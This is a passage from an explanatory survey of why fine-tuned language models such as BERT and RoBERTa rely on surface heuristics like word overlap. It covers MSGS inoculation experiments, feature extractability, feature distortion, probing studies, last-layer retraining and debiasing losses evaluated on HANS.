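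| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | Yes | No | 1 |
| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | No | Yes | 0 |

In the ambiguous experiments, the two rules give the same label for every training sentence. In the inoculation experiments, they give different labels for 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the roughly 10,000 training sentences (about 10, 30 or 100 examples), and those sentences are labelled according to the linguistic rule. These examples play the same role as counterexamples in MNLI.

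The test sentences come from different templates than the training sentences, so a model can't succeed by recognising a template. In tasks that depend on particular words, such as irregular verbs, the test words also differ from the training words.

### The linguistic bias score

Warstadt and colleagues summarise each result with a linguistic bias score (LBS). It is the Matthews correlation, a standard measure of agreement between two sets of yes-or-no labels, applied here to the model's answers and the labels that the linguistic rule gives. Let *a* be the number of test sentences with label 1 that the model gets right, and *b* the number it gets wrong. Let *c* be the number with label 0 that it gets right, and *d* the number it gets wrong. Then

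LBS = (*ac* − *bd*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *d*)(*c* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)).

If the model follows the linguistic rule on 40 of the 50 test sentences with each label, then *a* = *c* = 40 and *b* = *d* = 10, so the score is (1,600 − 100) / 2,500 = 0.6. The two rules give opposite answers on every test sentence, so the model follows the surface rule on the other 20 of the 100 sentences. If it followed the surface rule on 80 and the linguistic rule on 20, the score would be −0.6.

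A score of 1 means that the model always followed the linguistic rule, and −1 means that it always followed the surface rule. A score of 0 could mean either that the model guessed or that it followed each rule half the time.

### Knowledge comes long before preference

Warstadt and colleagues tested 13 models with the RoBERTa design. They pretrained 12 of them from scratch on text from Wikipedia and self-published books, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The thirteenth was the smaller public RoBERTa, whose pretraining text they estimate at about 30 billion words. They fine-tuned each model on all 9 control tasks, and on all 20 ambiguous tasks at four levels of inoculation (including none). They repeated each of these combinations at three learning rates, for 267 fine-tuning runs per model and 3,471 in total.

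Most models scored close to 1 on most controls. The exceptions were the adjective and *eager*/*likely* features, which models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words handled poorly. The researchers left out results on the ambiguous tasks when a model scored below 0.7 on a relevant control, so failure to learn the features explains few of the remaining choices of a surface rule.

With no inoculation, the models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly chose the surface rule. Only the public RoBERTa tended towards the linguistic rule, and it still often chose the surface one. It did particularly well on tasks where the surface feature was the presence of *the*. There it usually ignored *the*, even though the word predicted the label perfectly, and used a linguistic feature such as the form of the main verb.

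The more text a model had seen in pretraining, the fewer inoculating examples it needed:

| Pretraining text | Share of inoculating examples at which the linguistic rule begins to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | The switch is never complete, even at 1% |
| 10 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion words | Partly switched already at 0% |

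This pattern resembles Tu and colleagues' conclusion that pretraining helps models learn from rare counterexamples. MSGS supports that conclusion with more controlled data, since the researchers know exactly which examples are informative.

One shouldn't apply the MSGS thresholds directly to MNLI. The 261 overlap counterexamples that McCoy and colleagues counted are under 0.07% of all MNLI pairs, less than the smallest proportion tested in MSGS, but 11% of the pairs with complete overlap, far more than the largest. It isn't obvious which percentage to compare with the thresholds, because the surface feature occurs in about half of MSGS's training sentences but in only 0.6% of MNLI's pairs. Warstadt and colleagues also expect entailment to require more pretraining than the features in MSGS, since it combines grammar, word meaning and knowledge of the world.

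The evidence that a linguistic preference appears between 1 billion and 30 billion words also depends on a single model, the public RoBERTa. Its training data included news and web text that the other 12 models weren't trained on, so the amount of text may not be the only reason for the difference. BERT's 3.3 billion words fall inside this range, so the experiment doesn't show whether BERT would have a linguistic preference.

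How strongly models prefer a surface rule depends on the surface feature. The models strongly preferred title case to the linguistic features, and had a weaker preference for the presence or order of *the* and *a*. They made little use of sentence length, and most chose the linguistic rule over it even without inoculation.

### MSGS in the BabyLM Challenge

The BabyLM Challenge, first held in 2023, invited teams to pretrain models on at most 10 million or 100 million words, roughly what a child might encounter. MSGS was one of its hidden tests, which the organisers released two weeks before results were due. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* reports these average scores:

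| Model | Pretraining text | MSGS |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, the best baseline | 10 million words | 0.10 |
| OPT, the best baseline | 100 million words | 0.13 |
| ELC-BERT, the winning entry | 10 million words | 0.29 |
| ELC-BERT, the winning entry | 100 million words | 0.47 |
| RoBERTa, smaller version | About 30 billion words | 0.24 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 2 trillion tokens | 0.26 |

Another entry, Contextualizer, scored 0.58 in a track with looser rules. If these scores are reliable, the amount of pretraining text matters less than the earlier experiment suggested. Llama 2 scored almost the same as RoBERTa after training on far more text, and ELC-BERT scored higher than both after training on a tiny fraction of that amount.

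It is hard to tell how strongly the models prefer linguistic rules, because the average scores may include control tasks. The challenge used 11 MSGS tasks, and *Not all layers are equally as important* (2023), which describes ELC-BERT, identifies five of them as controls. Models usually do very well on controls, and *Mini Minds* (2023), which describes another entry, reports scores above 0.9 on all but one type. If the averages cover all 11 tasks and a model scores 0.9 on each control, Llama 2's 0.26 implies an average of about −0.27 on the six ambiguous tasks, which is a preference for surface rules. ELC-BERT's 0.47 implies about 0.11. If the averages cover only the ambiguous tasks, both models have a modest linguistic preference.

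Each layer of ELC-BERT combines the outputs of all the earlier layers, using weights that the model learns, but the model was also trained for unusually long. Loáiciga, Fysikoudi and Sayeed (2025), in *Exploring smaller batch sizes for a high-performing BabyLM model architecture*, note that the 10-million-word version went through its text more than 2,000 times, while most other entries made about 20 passes. When they retrained it with less computation, it scored between 39 and 47 on MSGS, on a 100-point scale, compared with 29.4 for the original.

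This improvement is suspicious, because the retrained models seem to have learned very little grammar. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one, accuracy fell from 80% to between 44% and 52%, where guessing would give 50%. The new results may also not be on the same scale as the old one, since Loáiciga and colleagues describe their scores as average accuracies and the original is a correlation. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that less training gives a model a stronger linguistic preference. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* reports that the 2025 edition limited total training computation, which should make its entries easier to compare.

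### Pretraining can create a preference for sentence structure

Research on generating sentences is more encouraging. In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned models to turn statements into questions and active sentences into passives. The training examples fitted both a structural rule and a rule based on word order. For questions, a model could move either the main clause's auxiliary verb (such as *has*) or the first auxiliary to the front, the same two rules as in Warstadt's experiment with filtered text. For passives, it could move either the object or the second noun.

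The researchers then tested sentences on which the rules disagree. One of them is *Her walruses above my unicorns annoyed her quail*. The correct passive starts with *her quail*, but a model that moves the second noun will start with *my unicorns*. The table shows how often each model moved the right word to the front:

| Model | Pretrained | Questions, English | Questions, German | Passives, English | Passives, German |
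|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | No | 11% | 33% | 5% | 44% |
| Small transformer | No | 7% | 5% | 4% | 7% |
| T5 | Yes | 87% | – | 100% | – |
| Multilingual T5 | Yes | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BART | Yes | 96% | – | 100% | – |
| Multilingual BART | Yes | 59% | 82% | 80% | 98% |

The models without pretraining nearly always followed the word-order rule when they got a sentence wrong. They were also much smaller than the pretrained models, so the researchers randomised the pretrained models' weights and fine-tuned the randomised versions. Even at their best points in training, these moved the right word in at most 50% of cases. The preference for the structural rule therefore came from pretraining and not from the larger architecture alone.

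Multilingual T5 probably didn't learn the question rule from memorised examples. To do so, it would need to have seen a suitable statement next to the matching question. Mueller and colleagues searched 118 million English sentences from its pretraining text and found 13 pairs of statements and matching questions with two auxiliaries. All 13 fitted both the surface rule and the grammatical one. From these counts, they estimate that the model saw about two pairs that could distinguish the rules among several billion English sentences.

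Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, investigated which features of the text and the network produce this preference. They pretrained small T5-like models on different kinds of English and measured how often the models moved the correct auxiliary. Models trained on 5 million words of transcribed speech to children did so 73% of the time. With 100 million words, the rate was 67% for web text and 27% for Wikipedia. Models trained on Wikipedia needed a billion words to pass 50%.

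The researchers suggest that children hear a small vocabulary in short sentences, which makes grammatical patterns easier to find. But accuracy fell when the children's transcripts were added to the larger corpora, from 27% to 20% with Wikipedia and from 67% to 60% with web text.

The number of layers also mattered more than their width. One model with few, wide layers had more parameters than a narrower, deeper one, but did about the same on questions and significantly worse on passives. Adding parameters or pretraining on more words therefore doesn't guarantee a stronger preference for grammatical structure.

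A model can prefer grammar to one surface rule and not to another, so T5's success with passives is consistent with BERT's failure on the passives in HANS. The two tasks put grammar in competition with different surface rules. In T5's task, the grammatical rule was to move the object, and the surface rule was to move the second noun. HANS required BERT to compare the roles of nouns in two sentences, but word overlap offered an easier way to predict the label.

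### Why easy features win

One explanation for these differences is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns first and then rely on them. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work showing that networks first learn the examples that simple models can classify, and learn harder ones later.

Fine-tuning helps explain this tendency because an example has less influence once the model predicts its label confidently. Each example changes the model's scores in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Early in training on a task with two labels, *p* is about 0.5. If the model then learns a surface feature that raises *p* to 0.99, 1 − *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.01, and the example keeps only a fiftieth of its original influence, even though it still fits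 the grammatical rule. Counterexamples to the surface rule keep nearly all of their influence because the model gets them badly wrong, but there may be too few of them to change the rule it uses.

How simple a feature is for a model depends on what the model already represents. The publicly released RoBERTa often based its answers on the form of the main verb rather than on the word *the*, although *the* is much easier to detect with a computer program. Predicting which rule a model will adopt therefore requires measuring how easy each feature is for that model.

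### Measuring how easy a feature is to extract

Lovering and colleagues measure extractability by minimum description length (MDL), which combines how accurately a model can detect a feature with how many examples it needs. Imagine sending someone a list of labels that record whether each sentence has the feature. The receiver has the sentences and can train an identical model. The labels in a small first block cost one bit each. Both sides train on that block, then use the model's predictions to encode the next one, and so on with larger blocks. A label that the model predicts with probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits, so

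MDL = *n*₁ − Σ log₂ *p*(label | sentence),

where *n*₁ is the size of the first block and the sum covers all later labels.

Suppose a model guesses on its first 100 examples and then predicts the correct label with probability 0.99. Each later label takes only 0.0145 bits to encode, so 1,000 labels take about 113 bits. If the model needs 500 examples before it learns a different feature equally well, its 1,000 labels take about 507 bits. Accuracy at the end of training would be the same for both features, but their minimum description lengths (MDL) would differ because the model learned one much faster.

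The important quantity is MDL(*s*) / MDL(*t*), where *s* is a surface feature and *t* is a target feature that determines the label. If the description lengths in the example belong to *s* and *t* respectively, the ratio is 113 / 507 ≈ 0.22, so the surface feature is easier. A ratio above 1 means the target feature is easier.

Lovering and colleagues predicted that the lower this ratio, the more counterexamples a model needs before it uses the target feature. They first tested this on the artificial number sequences that Jha and colleagues had used, where the surface feature was whether the number 2 appeared. When the target was whether the number 1 appeared, which is just as easy to detect, the model made no errors once 0.1% of its training data were counterexamples. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was about 0.001, and the model failed even with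 a large share of counterexamples.

They then fine-tuned pretrained models to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The 20 datasets covered three aspects of English grammar, including subject-verb agreement, each paired with surface features such as sentence length, verb tense or the presence of certain words. For each dataset they found the smallest share of counterexamples, from 0% to 50%, with which the model performed almost perfectly. The rank correlations between this share and the MDL ratio were:

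| Model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 |
| T5 | −0.67 |
| LSTM with older word vectors | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 |

The negative sign means that models needed fewer counterexamples when the target feature was relatively easy. When the ratio was high enough, they learned the correct rule with no counterexamples, as the public RoBERTa sometimes did on MSGS.

For BERT and RoBERTa, the extractability of the surface feature alone predicted the result nearly as well, with correlations of −0.71 and −0.73. The extractability of the target feature alone predicted it much less well, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.14. How well a model represents grammar is therefore not enough to predict whether the model will use it.

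### Good probes and bad test scores

These results help explain how probes can find so much grammatical information in models that fail on challenge sets after fine-tuning. BERT and T5 could learn all 20 target features almost perfectly when no surface feature competed with them. But the models could still fail to use the same feature when an easier one predicted the label almost as well. Lovering and colleagues suggest that a model has encoded a grammatical feature well enough only if it is as available as the surface features of the text.

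This is a plausible explanation for the HANS results. Lovering and colleagues cite a study in which probes recovered who did what in a sentence from BERT's vectors with over 90% accuracy. BERT's vectors could contain this information, but it could still be harder to extract than the fact that the premise contains all the hypothesis's words. If a noun's role is harder to extract in a passive sentence, the theory also fits Min and colleagues' finding that a few hundred extra examples corrected BERT on swapped subjects and objects but not on passives. However, none of these experiments measured how easily word overlap can be extracted in MNLI, so applying the theory to HANS is still a conjecture.

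The way extractability was measured also makes the result less surprising. Most probes leave the model unchanged, but Lovering and colleagues retrained all of the model's weights to calculate MDL. They measured how quickly fine-tuning could teach the model each feature separately, then used that to predict which feature it would learn when both were available. The prediction is useful, but they acknowledge that the correlations don't prove that extractability causes a model to use a feature. Showing that would require changing a feature's extractability before fine-tuning and testing whether this changes which feature the model uses.

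In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) argue that probing should measure how much a representation helps a learner with a particular task, not just how much information it contains. By their measure, fastText, an older set of word vectors, gives a better inductive bias than BERT on some tasks. A model that represents more about language may therefore be a worse starting point for a simple task.

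*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that a probe trained to detect one kind of grammatical error often detects other kinds too, especially in larger models. Such models apparently represent grammaticality in a fairly general way. Whether they would rely on it after fine-tuning also depends on which surface features predict the labels and how easy those features are to extract.

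### The same bias under reinforcement learning

Many language models now go through reinforcement learning after pretraining. The model writes text, receives a numerical reward for it, and becomes more likely to write text that earns high rewards. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) tests whether extractability also matters in this kind of training.

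GPT-2 was trained to continue film reviews. It earned a high reward for positive text if the prompt had a target feature and for negative text if it didn't. In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of 10, and the target feature was a rating above 6. During training, the word *review* appeared before the rating whenever it was above 6, so the model could respond to that word and ignore the number.

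As in ordinary fine-tuning, the model did better on prompts that separated the two features when the target was relatively easy to extract. Harder targets also needed more counterexamples. Counterexamples had to make up 5% of the training prompts for the rating task, 1% for an easier task, and 50% for a task involving the number of spaces. The model earned high rewards on the easiest task without any counterexamples.

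These counterexamples contained the surface feature without the target. Learning to ignore the surface feature didn't always teach the model the right rule. When prompts had the target without the surface feature, more counterexamples clearly helped only in the rating task. Jha and colleagues had found the same limitation in their artificial experiments. In the space-counting task, a high share of counterexamples lowered the reward on prompts that had both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had begun to write negative text regardless of the prompt, because so few of its training prompts required anything else.

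GPT-2 is a small model by current standards, and each task had only one surface feature. The researchers also discarded runs that failed to earn a high reward on prompts with neither feature. They consider this normal practice because developers wouldn't use a model that had failed to learn the task.

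## Does fine-tuning damage or bypass what pretraining learned?

The third step of the exposure argument is that fine-tuning starts from the pretrained model's representations and keeps them. But fine-tuning might damage the representations so that they no longer work on unfamiliar inputs, or it might leave them intact while the model learns to answer without using them. Either would produce low scores on HANS, so distinguishing these possibilities requires evidence from inside the model or from retraining parts of it.

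### How fine-tuning can distort features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues make the clearest argument for damage in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022). A network's final layer, or classifier, turns its internal features into an answer. For a new task, the classifier usually starts with random weights, so its early answers are wrong, and fine-tuning reduces the errors by changing both the classifier and the features. The features change for inputs that resemble the fine-tuning examples but stay much the same for very different inputs. The classifier ends up fitting the changed features but not the unchanged ones. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

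They prove it for a network with two linear layers, *f*(*x*) = *v*ᵀ*Bx*, where the matrix *B* computes features from the input *x* and the classifier *v* combines them. For a training example with correct output *y*, gradient descent on the squared error changes *B* by a multiple of

(*y* − *v*ᵀ*Bx*) *v* *x*ᵀ.

If an input *u* is at right angles to every training input, then *x*ᵀ*u* = 0 and its features *Bu* never change.

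A simple version of their two-dimensional example shows why this matters. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers (*x*₁, *x*₂) and the correct output is their sum. Pretraining has produced a single feature, *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂, with *b*₁ = *b*₂ = 1. With a classifier weight of *v* = 1, this feature gives the correct output for every input. But the only fine-tuning example is (1, 0), with the output 1.

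If we train only the classifier, *v* moves to 1 and the network is right everywhere. If we train all the weights, starting from *v* = 0, *v* and *b*₁ rise together until their product is 1, while *b*₂ stays at 1. With very small steps, training keeps *b*₁² − *v*² constant, so it stops at *v* ≈ 0.79 and *b*₁ ≈ 1.27. The network fits its training example exactly but outputs 0.79 for the input (0, 1), where the right answer is 1. Starting from *v* = 2 instead gives an output of 1.82 for the same input.

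The general theorem puts a lower limit on the error that fine-tuning makes outside the span of its training inputs. The limit grows with

φ² = |(*v*₀ᵀ*v*\*)² − (*v*\*ᵀ*v*\*)²|,

where *v*₀ is the classifier's starting point and *v*\* is the ideal classifier. It shrinks as the error in the pretrained features grows, so it tells us little when those features are poor. When they are perfect, training the classifier alone gives no error on unfamiliar inputs, but fine-tuning from a random classifier gives some error at every point in training.

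This directly challenges step 3, because the proof takes the first two steps as given. It assumes that pretraining produced features that suit both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which could happen if the pretraining data covered both.

The analysis also suggests a remedy, which is to train the classifier alone before fine-tuning the whole network. In the small example, the classifier reaches *v* = 1 in the first stage. No error remains for the second stage to correct, so the features don't change.

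### The evidence from images

Kumar and colleagues tested these predictions on ten pairs of image datasets. In one, they fine-tuned a network on sketches and tested it on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same kinds of object. The table gives average accuracy:

| Training method | Images like the training set | Images unlike the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the whole network | 85.1% | 59.3% |
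| Train only the classifier | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Train the classifier, then the whole network | 85.7% | 68.9% |

On eight of the ten out-of-distribution tests, fine-tuning the whole network did worse than training only the classifier. The gap was largest in the experiment with sketches, where fine-tuning scored 55.5% and training only the classifier scored 79.7%. The two exceptions were tests whose designers had closely copied the original dataset. On one of these, fine-tuning scored 92.3% and training only the classifier scored 82.7%.

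Training for too long does not fully explain the harm. Even when the researchers used the out-of-distribution test itself to choose the best stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training the classifier alone.

In a dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features by an average distance of 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones. With the two-stage method, these distances were about 20 times smaller. The features of unfamiliar images moved less, as predicted, but only by about 11%, whereas in the linear model, features at right angles to the training data don't move at all.

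None of these experiments used text. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) extends the analysis to language models, using an approximation that holds when fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. Under this approximation, how much an input's features change depends on its similarity to each training example, by a measure computed from the network, as well as on the classifier's starting weights and the model's initial errors. Training the classifier first reduces those errors, so the two-stage method could protect a language model's features too. But whether distortion causes the failures on HANS depends on what fine-tuning does to a model such as BERT.

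### What changes inside BERT

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) trained probes to recover several kinds of linguistic information from the smaller BERT's word vectors, before and after the model was fine-tuned on MNLI. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of correct labels a probe finds with the share of its labels that are correct. The last column is for a network of the same design with random weights.

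| Information | Pretrained BERT | After MNLI | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.5 | 97.4 | 83.9 |
| Types of phrase | 84.4 | 82.2 | 71.5 |
| Grammatical links between words | 95.5 | 94.9 | 77.3 |
| Who did what to whom | 92.9 | 92.5 | 77.8 |

The score in the last row matters most for HANS, and it fell by only 0.4 points. Scores varied by about 0.7 points between fine-tuning runs, so this drop could be due to chance. Only the score for types of phrase fell by more than a point. If fine-tuning had destroyed BERT's grammatical information, these scores should have moved much closer to those for random weights.

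Merchant and colleagues also compared the two models without looking for particular kinds of information. They took the vectors of 5,000 words, measured how similar each pair was within each model, and correlated the two sets of similarities. At the second-to-last of BERT's 12 layers the correlation was still 0.84, and the lower layers had hardly changed. Keeping most layers fixed during fine-tuning did not significantly lower MNLI accuracy, as long as the last two could change.

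In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) reached a similar conclusion from five language tasks. Fine-tuning moved examples with different labels further apart but largely preserved the original arrangement of the vectors.

These results count against the idea that fine-tuning erases grammar, but they don't rule out feature distortion. In the small example above, the pretrained feature still contained useful information about both inputs after fine-tuning, but one classifier weight no longer suited both. Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed BERT's vectors much more for MNLI text than for Wikipedia sentences, the kind of imbalance that feature distortion predicts. They didn't measure the change for HANS pairs, which have MNLI's two-part format but very different sentences.

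There is some evidence of distortion in other language models. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (2023) argues that fine-tuning distorts features in RoBERTa. However, it studies whether a system can recognise that a text is unlike its training data, and a model could get worse at this without getting worse at labelling the text.

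Feature distortion also explains BERT's errors poorly. A mismatch between features and classifier could push answers in either direction, as the outputs of 0.79 and 1.82 show. But McCoy and colleagues found that almost all of BERT's errors on HANS go in one direction and occur where word overlap wrongly suggests entailment. A learned preference for word overlap directly explains this pattern, while feature distortion alone does not.

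### Losing a behaviour without losing the information

Fine-tuning can still make a model behave worse. *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (2021) tested models on a fill-in-the-blank version of NLI, like the one Rajaee and colleagues used. Before fine-tuning, the models did reasonably well on HANS. As they trained on more examples, accuracy on ordinary test pairs rose, but median accuracy on HANS's invalid lexical overlap pairs fell below 10%, while on the valid pairs it reached 100%.

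This is the most direct evidence that fine-tuning harms a model's handling of HANS. However, accuracy rose on the valid pairs as it fell on the invalid ones, so some of the drop may come from the model answering "entailment" more often rather than losing an ability to analyse sentences. That would fit the bias towards entailment that Rajaee and colleagues saw after a few examples.

The result also shows that the failure can occur without a randomly initialised classifier. In a fill-in-the-blank task, the model answers through the word predictions it learned in pretraining, so fine-tuning doesn't need a new, untrained layer. The paper suggests instead that fine-tuning overfits the model to a small dataset with few or no counterexamples. This explanation attributes the failure more to the fine-tuning data than to any fault in the pretrained features.

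Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that more pretraining can make a model's abilities easier to disturb. They studied OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. After instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good responses, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute this, based on experiments and theory, to a gradual increase in sensitivity, so that the same change to the weights does more harm after longer pretraining. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) examines the role of learning rates in this problem.

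This finding shouldn't be used to explain BERT's failures. Springer and colleagues measured performance on general benchmarks, not challenge sets, and RoBERTa, which had much more pretraining than BERT, did better on HANS in tests by Tu and colleagues. The finding does weaken any version of step 3 that assumes longer pretraining always helps a model keep more of what it knows during fine-tuning.

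### Which pretrained features does fine-tuning reuse?

A model can keep all its features and still rely on only some of them. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) works out which features a very simple network will use. The network, called a diagonal linear network, multiplies each input feature by a weight β and adds up the results. Each β is the product of a first-layer weight and a second-layer weight, with a matching pair of weights for negative values.

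Such a product grows slowly if both factors are close to zero, and faster if one is already large. Pretraining produces large first-layer weights for the features it uses. Before fine-tuning, the researchers reset the second layer, much as one gives BERT a new classifier. The network can then reuse a feature from pretraining with only a small change to the second layer, whereas for a feature that pretraining did not use, the weights in both layers must grow.

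Many different sets of weights can fit the fine-tuning data. Anguita and colleagues prove that training selects the set with the smallest total penalty, where the penalty on a feature with weight β is

*q*(β) = (√*k* / 4) × [1 − √(1 + 4β² / *k*) + (2β / √*k*) arcsinh(2β / √*k*)].

The value of *k* depends on the weight β₀ that the feature had at the end of pretraining:

√*k* = 2*c*(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (β₀ / *c*)²)) + γ².

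Here *c* is the overall scale of the weights before pretraining, λ describes the balance between the two layers at that point, and γ is the value the researchers reset the second layer to.

When *c* = 0.001, λ = 0 and γ = 0, √*k* is about 2.002 for a feature with a pretrained weight of 1, and giving that feature a weight of 1 in fine-tuning adds a penalty of about 0.23. For a feature that pretraining didn't use, √*k* is 0.004 and the penalty for the same weight is about 2.95. The penalty is nearly 13 times as large for the unused feature, so the network will tend to solve the new task with features it already has.

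This supports step 3, but it does not by itself favour grammar over word overlap. Pretraining plausibly teaches a model to track repeated words as well as grammatical roles, because a word that has appeared once in a passage is likely to appear again. If both features are available from pretraining, the penalty depends on how strongly pretraining used each one, not on which is the right basis for judging entailment.

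If the two features always agreed in the fine-tuning data, the data would determine only the sum of their weights, say 1. The slope of the penalty is ½ arcsinh(2β / √*k*), so the total penalty is smallest when β / √*k* is the same for both features. The network would therefore divide the weight between them in proportion to √*k*, which in this example is almost proportional to the pretrained weight.

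With equal pretrained weights, overlap and grammar would each get half. If pretraining had given overlap a weight of 2 and grammar a weight of 1, overlap would get two-thirds. If a HANS pair then had a value of +1 for overlap, suggesting entailment, and −1 for grammar, the network's output would be 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. It would answer "entailment" even though it still used the grammatical feature. This resembles the earlier finding that models favour the features they can most easily extract.

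The preference for pretrained features also depends on how the network starts. If we set γ to 10 in the example above, √*k* becomes about 102 for the pretrained feature and 100 for the unused one. Their penalties then differ by about 2%, so fine-tuning barely distinguishes between them. Anguita and colleagues show that a large starting scale *c* has the same effect. They also prove that no setting gives a network both the strongest dependence on pretrained features and the strongest preference for solutions that use only a few features.

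They tested the theory on image-classification networks and on small transformers that do arithmetic. The starting scales affected generalisation in the image networks roughly as predicted, though not every setting ranked in the expected order. The researchers point out that real networks are nonlinear, and that they could not control how many features the image tasks shared. The theory shows how a model can reuse its pretraining and still follow a surface rule, but nobody can directly measure BERT's values of √*k* for overlap and grammar.

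### Retraining only the last layer

If a fine-tuned model has the right features but gives them too little weight, replacing its classifier should help. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a model in the usual way on data with a misleading cue. Then they discarded its classifier, froze the remaining layers, and trained a new classifier on a small set of held-out examples. Every combination of label and cue was equally common in this set, so the cue no longer predicted the label.

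One of their image tasks was to tell waterbirds from landbirds when most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. In one version, every bird in the training data had the matching background. The network got 38.4% right in its worst group of test images, where birds and backgrounds didn't match. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, worst-group accuracy was 94%. The network had learned to recognise the birds even though the background alone was enough to classify every training image.

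They also applied the method to BERT after fine-tuning on MNLI. The misleading cue was the presence of negation words such as *no* and *never*, which often accompany contradictions. The researchers divided the test pairs by label and by whether they contained such a word, and reported accuracy on the worst group:

| Method | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.9% | 82.8% |
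| New classifier on balanced data | 74.7% | 82.1% |
| Training the whole network to do well on its worst group | 77.7% | 81.4% |

Retraining the classifier produced about three-quarters of the improvement from training the whole network differently. Ordinary fine-tuning had evidently kept most of the information needed to avoid relying on the negation cue.

*UNMASK* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, reports a contrary result. Retraining only the last layer, the classifier, lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy on MNLI from 62.1% to 37.9% and left RoBERTa's almost unchanged at about 71%. A variant with further fine-tuning raised BERT's accuracy to 68.6%. These figures are imprecise because the worst group contained only 87 pairs and the averages come from three runs. But a 24-point fall is too large to dismiss, and last-layer retraining is not a dependable remedy for BERT.

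Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on images that combined an easy cue, a handwritten 0 or 1, with a harder one. The networks usually learned both, but they did not learn the harder cue well when it was a photograph of a car or truck and the digit predicted the label every time. A cue that is perfectly reliable and much easier can therefore keep a network from learning the alternative well. Word overlap in MNLI is less reliable, since it predicts the wrong label for about a tenth of the pairs with complete overlap.

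Success with negation doesn't show that the method would work on HANS. BERT's classifier uses only the summary vector *C*, while the probes that Merchant and colleagues used to find grammatical roles used the vectors of individual words. BERT could keep the information about who paid whom in its word vectors without passing it on to *C* in a form a new classifier could use. The earlier parts of the network would then also have to change, even though fine-tuning had destroyed nothing.

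### Changing the loss instead of the data

Fine-tuning BERT on the same examples with a different loss is another way to test what it can still do. If this improves its results on HANS, neither missing knowledge nor unavoidable damage can fully explain the original failure. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) proposed an early method of this kind. The method trains one model using only features known to be misleading, then trains a second to focus on the examples the first predicted poorly.

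*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) compared several versions. Each begins with a bias-only model, which for HANS uses only features of the words that the two sentences share. In the simplest version, an example counts for less in training if the bias-only model predicts its label. If that model gives the correct label a probability of *b*, the example's weight is 1 − *b*.

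Among MNLI pairs with complete overlap, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 entailed pairs and 261 non-entailed pairs. Suppose the bias-only model gives every such pair an 89.2% probability of entailment. Each entailed pair then has a weight of 0.108 and each non-entailed pair 0.892. Each group has a total weight of about 233, so complete overlap no longer predicts the label.

A more common version is the product of experts. For each label, it multiplies the main model's probability by the bias-only model's, then rescales the results to sum to one:

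combined probability ∝ *p*(label) × *b*(label).

Training adjusts the main model so that its output, combined with the bias-only model's, gives the correct answer. The main model therefore learns little from examples where the bias-only model is confidently right, but must learn enough to outweigh the bias-only model where it is confidently wrong. At test time, the main model runs alone.

These losses raise HANS accuracy by a few points. *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (2022) collects seven results for methods that target a known heuristic. The methods improve overall HANS accuracy by 1.4 to 7.2 points, to between 66.2% and 72.0%, while MNLI accuracy stays between 82.8% and 84.5%. Debiased focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the bias-only model predicts well, scores highest. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019), which introduced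 that loss, reports a gain of 7.4 points.

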